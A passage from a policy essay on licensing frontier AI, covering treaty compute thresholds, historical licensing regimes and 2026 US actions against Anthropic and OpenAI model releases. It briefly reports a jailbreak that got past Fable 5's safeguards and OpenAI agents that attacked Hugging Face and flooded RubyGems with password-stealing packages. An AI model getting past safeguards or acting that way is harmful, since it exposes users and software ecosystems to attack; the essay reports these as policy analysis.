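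The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low to leave room for better algorithms. They set the cluster limit at 16 chips because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

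Better algorithms would weaken even these limits. At the rates in the earlier table, 16 chips running for 90 days could reproduce the 32,000-chip run after about seven years if the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, four years if it fell by a factor of 6, and less than three years if it fell by a factor of 16. A halt meant to last for decades would fail long before its planned end. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden algorithmic advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

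They reject monitoring consumer computers, which they call "certainly not morally desirable". The draft treaty restricts research instead. Governments would have to control or prohibit work that could greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it needs. The restrictions would also cover better AI chips and training methods that could escape monitoring. For prohibited topics, the ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks.

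To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. So the treaty would put thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of researchers under some degree of observation to avoid monitoring hundreds of millions of home computers.

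### Does the agreement cover or intrude more than necessary?

The agreement's middle band could reach well beyond large developers. A 90-day run of 10²² operations needs only about $160,000 of hardware. A university planning such a run would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present, and either could refuse. Yet Scher and colleagues say that models trained at this scale have so far appeared innocuous. They want the band monitored partly as a safety margin and partly so that officials would notice if small runs began to produce stronger models. The second purpose does not obviously require permission, since a registration rule would also give officials the data.

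The draft lets officials exempt safe activities such as self-driving cars, which narrows its reach, and it acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, even a graduate student who miscounted operations.

A wide margin is easier to defend if a model could kill everyone and nobody can predict which training run will produce it. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who fears only the smaller disasters described in the FRONTIER Act would find a ban at 10²⁴ operations hard to justify.

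Inspectors can check the size of a training run from usage logs, which is less intrusive than examining the developer's code and data. But the draft treaty would also have officials check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, so the developer would have to show them all its training code and data. The draft limits copying, requires a record of who looked at what, and directs the treaty's technical staff to develop better verification methods.

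Whether the research ban is necessary depends on where algorithmic progress comes from, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Much of the measured progress may come from a few old inventions that save more compute as runs get larger. In that case, capping the size of runs would itself slow progress, and the argument for restricting research would be weaker. Alternatively, most of the progress may come from better training data. A ban on new algorithms would then leave most of it unaffected, and officials would have to control how people select and write training text. The draft's approved list covers selecting and generating data, but this makes the restriction considerably broader than a ban on a few kinds of mathematics.

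The ban might also fail. Barnett notes that researchers could move to uncooperative countries, that governments may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors, and that interviews with humans would be much less useful once AI systems did the research. A research ban that didn't stop the decline would be a serious intrusion with little benefit. In the United States, any such ban would also have to comply with constitutional protections for speech and research.

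Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and joint control by several countries. But comparing the agreement with an unrestrained race doesn't show that the agreement is better than a narrower law with fewer opportunities for abuse. They would answer that no narrower law would prevent superintelligence.

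### Can a narrower law hold?

Most advocates of licensing want something much narrower than MIRI's treaty. They can argue that the greatest danger will come from the newest models, which need more compute every year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. By the time a university could reproduce today's best model, defenders would have much stronger models and several years' experience with the threat.

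Small developers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over ten years with its own experiments, which suggest that the gain may have been only about 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Epoch AI uses the same work to derive a yearly gain of 2.23-fold for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, the 32,000-chip run would still take about 2,900 chips after three years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so Epoch's rate is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The runs that worry regulators are also far larger than the 10¹⁶-operation runs for which the estimated gain was so small.

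Even if the newest models are always the most dangerous, older ones don't become safe. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can do so whether or not a better model exists. Epoch AI points out that soon after the leading models can give such help, novices may have enough compute to train such a model themselves. The advocates' argument therefore holds only for dangers that defenders can keep up with, and leaves the others permanently unaddressed.

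Legislators can also let the threshold rise. Belfield says the 10²⁶ threshold should increase over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He expects that by 2030 a leading run could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and require hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any university or start-up could raise. If the threshold rose fivefold a year, along with the largest runs, it would reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ after three years, and ordinary developers would be in no danger of crossing it. But if the computation needed to match a given model fell by a factor of three each year, somebody could by then reproduce the original 10²⁶ model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3,400 times less than the new threshold. A rising threshold therefore keeps the number of regulated companies small by no longer regulating capabilities that were once covered. Belfield says that significant algorithmic improvements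 would make his proposals much less compelling.

A spending or revenue test protects small developers more directly. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion a year, a university with 150 chips would be exempt however efficient its algorithms became, and no official could change that by adjusting a technical limit. This is the best available answer to the fear that regulation will eventually extend to individuals, but it means some dangerous models may go unregulated. In the middle row of the first table, the hardware for the run costs $6 million after three years, less than 1 percent of the spending that would trigger the law. After an accident in a small laboratory, a later legislature would be under heavy pressure to regulate small developers, even if earlier legislators had promised to leave them alone.

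## What earlier licensing systems did with their powers

Later legislators can drop a promise to leave small developers alone whenever they want. Governments have held similar powers over reactors, medicines, airplanes and software for decades, and China and the European Union already regulate AI models. If the strong claim is right, we would expect each of these regulators to have abused its power, no matter how the law was written.

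### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended a federal monopoly and let American companies build and run reactors under license. A utility needed one permit to build a plant and another, years later, to operate it. Nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret, so regulators have mostly focused enforcement on license holders. Inspectors work permanently at the plants, and operators must report their own malfunctions.

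The Atomic Energy Commission, the first US regulator of nuclear power, also had the job of promoting it. Critics thought the commission was too soft on the industry, and in 1974 Congress gave the licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's rules multiplied, especially after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to satisfy rules issued after construction had begun. Delay also added interest costs. A utility that had borrowed $3 billion at 10 percent owed another $300 million for each year the plant stood idle.

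The worst case was the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans, and the local county refused to take part in one. The NRC eventually granted the license anyway, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, so the county had in effect used a federal safety rule to block it.

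Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in American nuclear construction costs was caused by regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that "soft" factors such as labor supervision accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But soft costs are hard to separate from the effects of regulation, since a builder who must document and redo more work also needs more supervisors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found much milder increases in several other countries, and falling costs in some. Those countries also regulate reactors, so licensing alone does not explain the American increase, though the way the United States licensed reactors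 might.

The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, received their license in 2012 and started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the expected cost. Much of the delay and extra cost came from an unfinished design, badly made components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. The regulator surely deserves some credit for that record, but nobody knows how many accidents a more lenient one would have allowed. Utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed a great many people.

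Congress began to push back seriously with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, lowered fees for advanced reactors, and set a 25-month deadline for some applications at existing sites. In 2025 President Trump ordered 18-month deadlines for new reactors. These corrections came about four decades after the worst delays.

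### Drugs

In 1937, 105 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. According to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, the outcry led to a 1938 law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally had 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could sell the drug.

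Frances Kelsey, an FDA doctor, kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market because she thought its maker had tested it badly. But the law barely controlled unapproved drugs that companies handed out for research. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and that ten American women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. An AI law that covers only public release leaves a similar gap for internal use.

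The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to get FDA approval of their plans before testing a drug on people, and to prove that the drug worked as well as that it was safe. The amendments also removed the FDA's deadline for deciding on applications, so an application could wait indefinitely. Paperwork had been growing before the amendments and continued to grow afterward. One company submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968.

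In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, some 25 more than actually appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

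He estimated that patients saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying useless drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because there was less competition. Overall, the amendments cost as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

The biggest weakness of this estimate is that he attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Chemists may have already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Better science had also made safety tests more expensive.

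They used Britain as a comparison, because it shared these conditions but did not demand proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their main statistical model gives an effect of 0.85 on the natural logarithm of cost, so the increase is

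exp(0.85) ≈ 2.3 times

Other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8. Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions that would make the effect look small, but regulation still accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs. So Peltzman was right that the amendments discouraged new drugs, but he probably overstated how much.

Having fewer new drugs might not matter if the missing ones were useless. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, and Peltzman replied that its list of important drugs was subjective. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. According to Seidman, Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs but declined to vouch for any. One of them, practolol, had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than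 the American alternative. But the delay also protected Americans from a drug that damaged some patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them, and that its maker withdrew from general use a few years after the hearings.

The FDA also had an incentive to be too careful. Its commissioner said in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but people dying for lack of a drug usually don't know that it could have existed. An AI licensing office would face the same pressure, since the press would cover an attack committed with a model's help but not the delay of a model that might have helped find a cure.

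Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. According to FDA staff members, one official with the power to block them distrusted drug companies and thought doctors already had enough medicines. This was overreach of means, without corruption or a hidden agenda. The agency corrected it. Its managers had begun removing bottlenecks in 1970, and they took seriously the evidence of William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared particular drugs in Britain and the United States. By 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly.

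The FDA and Congress later made larger corrections. *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development* reports that the FDA created its Fast Track program in 1988 in response to AIDS, and that three more programs for speeding up important drugs existed by 2012. In 1992 Congress let companies pay fees toward the cost of review. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used a special designation or a faster pathway.

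The fees also made the FDA dependent on the industry, as Stigler might have predicted. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, and the share of applications that succeeded rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000. This may be because companies submitted better drugs or because officials became more lenient. But well-chosen relaxation can have very large benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

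### Aircraft

An American aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each design, another for its production line, and a third for every plane it builds. The FAA finds violations through inspections and mandatory defect reports. Pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially with some protection from punishment, and a separate agency investigates accidents.

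From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines, excluding small commuter planes, had no crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, better training and the airlines' fear of bad publicity all contributed, so certification explains only part of this record.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, because it could never hire enough engineers to inspect everything. By the time Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, the agency had delegated most of the work to the company. The plane had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and two of its pilots misled the FAA about the change.

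A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a sensor failed. The FAA then estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

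Licensing can also fail in the opposite way from overreach. An agency that lacks the experts to do its own tests may approve what the company tells it, and AI regulators would face a similar shortage.

The FAA has also been too strict. By 2013 the cost of certifying small private planes had discouraged so much new design, including safety improvements, that Congress ordered the agency to simplify its rules, which it did by 2017. Congress had earlier stopped regulating airline routes and fares but kept safety certification, so a government can abolish an economic license and keep a safety license for the same industry.

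### Encryption

At the start of the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign messages. They generally allowed companies to export ordinary commercial software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number.

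Here too the regulator had fixed a technical threshold while computers improved. In 1998 a group of activists built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try about 90 billion keys a second. It broke a message with a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed it could have tried every 40-bit key in

1.1 × 10¹² ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds

Foreign customers of American companies were buying encryption that hardly protected them, while anyone abroad could download strong encryption written by others. The export rule burdened banks and software companies far more than spies. Exporters who openly broke it were easy to find, but nobody could recall the software once it had been copied.

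The encryption export rule also became one of the clearest cases of officials stretching a licensing power to serve another policy. In 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. It was using export licenses to get the access it had failed to win through its domestic backdoor plan.

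The controls then mostly collapsed. Companies complained that they were losing sales, the *Bernstein* litigation challenged the licensing of code, and foreign competitors kept improving. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption after a single technical review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what the restrictions had achieved. The restrictions did lasting damage, because many servers and browsers continued to support the weak "export-grade" keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern systems use them.

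The government never gave up the power itself, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026.

### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required approval for public generative AI services that can influence public opinion or "mobilize" society, which in practice covers most public chatbots. A company must pass a security assessment and complete a filing before launch, so the filing works as a license. An app that only uses someone else's approved model goes through a simpler registration with local officials. Sabio (2026) explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that internal research and tools used only by a company's own staff generally fall outside the system. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very large model without this approval.

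The system has grown quickly. In June 2026 there were 988 filed services and 598 registered applications, according to Sabio. By October 31 there were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a 26 percent rise in filed services in four months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these are not counts of models or companies. Still, they show that a licensing requirement can coexist with a busy industry. Nobody can tell how restrictive the process is, because the notices list only successful applications, not those that officials refused or that companies never made.

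Enforcement starts with public information. A service must display its model's name and filing number, so officials, competitors and users can check it against the public list. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months. The targets included services that had skipped the filing and tools for making fake videos or cloning voices. Local offices have also issued warnings and temporary suspensions to small companies, in one case for reselling access to ChatGPT. Neither the campaign nor these local actions required monitoring data centers.

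The political rules require providers to respect "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content the authorities prohibit. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden subjects and no more than 5 percent of those on a list of permitted ones. The 5 percent limit is meant to stop companies from blocking too much, but the government still decides what is permitted.

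Chinese officials are using this power for its intended purpose. Jayapal's charters got some credit for declaring their second aims openly, because American voters could reject them. Chinese voters cannot reject their government's aims, and a safety license does not need to address criticism of the government. China's system therefore fails the purpose test by design. It also shows what an aspiring autocrat elsewhere could do with a working license. The license did not make the Chinese government authoritarian, however, since the government had censored the internet for many years before it licensed AI.

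### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get permission to train a model. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when a model's training has used, or will foreseeably use, more than 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", and their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

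The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €40 billion in turnover could owe €1.2 billion, far more than California's $1 million penalty.

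Officials can also stop a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Like the stop orders in the American bills, this power does not amount to a licensing requirement.

The Commission moved quickly but mildly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Act openly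 makes the Commission responsible for both copyright and catastrophic risk, although the two are unrelated. If a company's answers are inadequate, officials can evaluate the model themselves.

People outside the regulator help it detect violations. Engineers and contractors can send anonymous reports, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The article quotes a technology executive who expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

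So far the Act's gaps are easier to see than its excesses. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the law applies mainly to models on the EU market and may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. If "property" means only physical property, as it may, the attack on Hugging Face would not count. OpenAI reported that attack anyway, but it did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

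The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI finds this reading persuasive because the reports are meant to alert officials to growing dangers. However, the Commission has widened a legal duty without a vote, which is a concern for anyone who fears overreach. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, which limits the Commission's power somewhat, but a company might hesitate to defy the only body that enforces the rules.

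In the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, EU legislators postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. Because most of the postponed duties had not yet applied to anyone, the delay is weak evidence that the EU can take back a power its officials are already using.

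### The three tests applied

| System | Scope | Means | Purpose | Cut back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Fits the danger | Probably too costly; how far is disputed | Mostly safety | Partly, from 2024 |
| Drugs | Fits the danger, widened in 1962 to cover effectiveness | Too slow, most clearly for heart drugs | Health | Yes, mainly from 1988 |
| Aircraft | Fits the danger | Too strict for light planes, too lax for the 737 MAX | Safety | Yes for light planes; delegation tightened in 2020 |
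| Encryption | Far too wide | Ineffective and harmful to security | Stretched to gain access to keys | Mostly, by 2000 |
| China's AI filings | Wide; covers most public chatbots | Light for apps, heavy for models | Includes political censorship | No; still growing |
| EU AI Act | Narrow for the strictest model duties | Too early to judge | Safety and other declared aims | Other duties delayed in 2026 |

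None of the four older regulators passed every test throughout its history, which gives the strong claim some support. But their failures differed widely in seriousness. The heart-drug delays lasted about four years and ended when managers saw the evidence, while Chinese censorship shows no sign of ending. Design also mattered. The FDA became slower after Congress removed its deadline and faster after Congress gave it more money and staff, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that written rules don't matter.

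The history of these powers only partly fits Higgs's ratchet. Most of the expansions followed a disaster or public scandal, as he would expect. But the reductions were often large, although they usually took decades and needed an organized group, such as AIDS activists or software companies, that knew it was losing something.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Using the table to estimate the probability of overreach would be a mistake, because between two and five of the six systems overreached, depending on how bad a failure must be to count. The encryption and Chinese systems overreached by almost any standard, while those for drugs, reactors and light aircraft did so only if excessive delay or cost is enough. The EU's system may still overreach.

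People also remember these cases because something dramatic happened in them. Uneventful licensing, such as 80 years of sensible elevator regulation, rarely becomes the subject of a famous paper. Abuses that stayed secret are missing too. To estimate how often licensing systems overreach, a researcher would need a full list of such systems, a random sample from it, and a definition of overreach fixed before looking at the results.

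Even a random sample of six cases would be too small to show how common overreach is. If three of six randomly chosen regulators had overreached, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12 to 88 percent, so overreach could be fairly rare or very common.

### Where the analogies break down

A nuclear-style license could cover large AI training sites much as it covers reactors, which need rare fuel and stay in one place, but it would no longer control a model once its weights leaked. Engineers also know what a meltdown is and can measure radiation, while nobody has a comparable instrument for telling whether a model is dangerous.

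Drug regulators test a fixed substance for a stated use. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for considering approval regulation of frontier AI, notes that the FDA has approved over 800 medical devices that use AI, but each has a specific medical job. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its abilities can change when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. Approval can also take longer than a major change in capability. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber capability in about seven months, while the FDA's median approval time, even after improving, was 17 months.

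Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. If humanity might not recover from the first serious AI accident, regulators can't learn that way, though they can study near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. Like aviation regulators, AI regulators face a shortage of expert inspectors, and theirs may be worse.

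Encryption is the critics' best precedent because it resembles AI most closely in how easily it spreads. But one programmer could write a strong encryption program on a home computer, while a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips to train. Encryption also mainly protects people, so weakening it did harm from the start. That argument would be much harder to make for a model that could help build a biological weapon.

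China and the EU avoid these mismatches because they regulate AI itself, but neither requires a license for training. The Chinese regulator mostly deals with publicly available online services, and none of the six regulators has ever had to find a secret training run.

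## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use new AI models from two companies, although no AI licensing law existed. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its own. Both companies had shown officials their models in advance, so the government didn't have to search for the developers.

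### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected partners for defensive work. Officials responded by drafting an executive order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30.

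Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to have a model assessed, give officials early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

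The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing limits only this review process, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already had by law. The order also creates no right that can be enforced in court, so a company could not sue the government for breaking the president's promise. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned on June 4 that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary process. It also pointed out that developers might not know in advance whether their models met the secret criteria.

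### The Fable and Mythos order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company as saying the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

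Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak" that bypassed Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the problem seriously and says it claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to this source, the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. These sources are all anonymous, and each has an interest in defending their own side.

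Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

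According to Dawn, the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. News Times reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right, since the letter named a danger but contained no explanation of what made it likely.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's report included one working demonstration of an attack, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If these results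 are right, the order kept very little from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Amazon would not discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of June 26, it let listed organizations use Mythos again, though Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could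 reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick used the vague term "alignment" with US interests to describe what the two weeks of work had ensured for Fable.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside federal testers, and computing power for federal research. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days.

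### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never before used one to cut off every foreigner.

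Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The regulation is an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians. The statute requires public notice, and Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked whether the department had given it.

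Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something, an assumption that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology or its source code. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights. Commerce's earlier advice on cloud computing also suggests that such use is not an export, and Mayer Brown traces that advice to three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The order would also have applied to engineers at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, and the department had a much stronger case for restricting their access.

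The government's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through the chat window, giving it access starts to look like transferring technology. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation alone should not turn every answer into an export.

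The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That could justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so it covered even a Canadian's request for help with a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before a judge had ruled on it. The department's legal theory was doubtful, but it had obtained full compliance within hours because few companies will risk criminal penalties to find out whether an order is valid.

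### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, cited security concerns and asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios describes this as the first such request to an American AI company.

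OpenAI released the preview on June 26. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve every customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems.

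After nearly two weeks of talks, the administration approved a broad launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public got the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman describes a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A drug company waits far longer than 13 days for approval, but it knows what it has to prove. OpenAI negotiated with two cabinet secretaries who had no published standard to apply.

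### From the August framework to the December deadline

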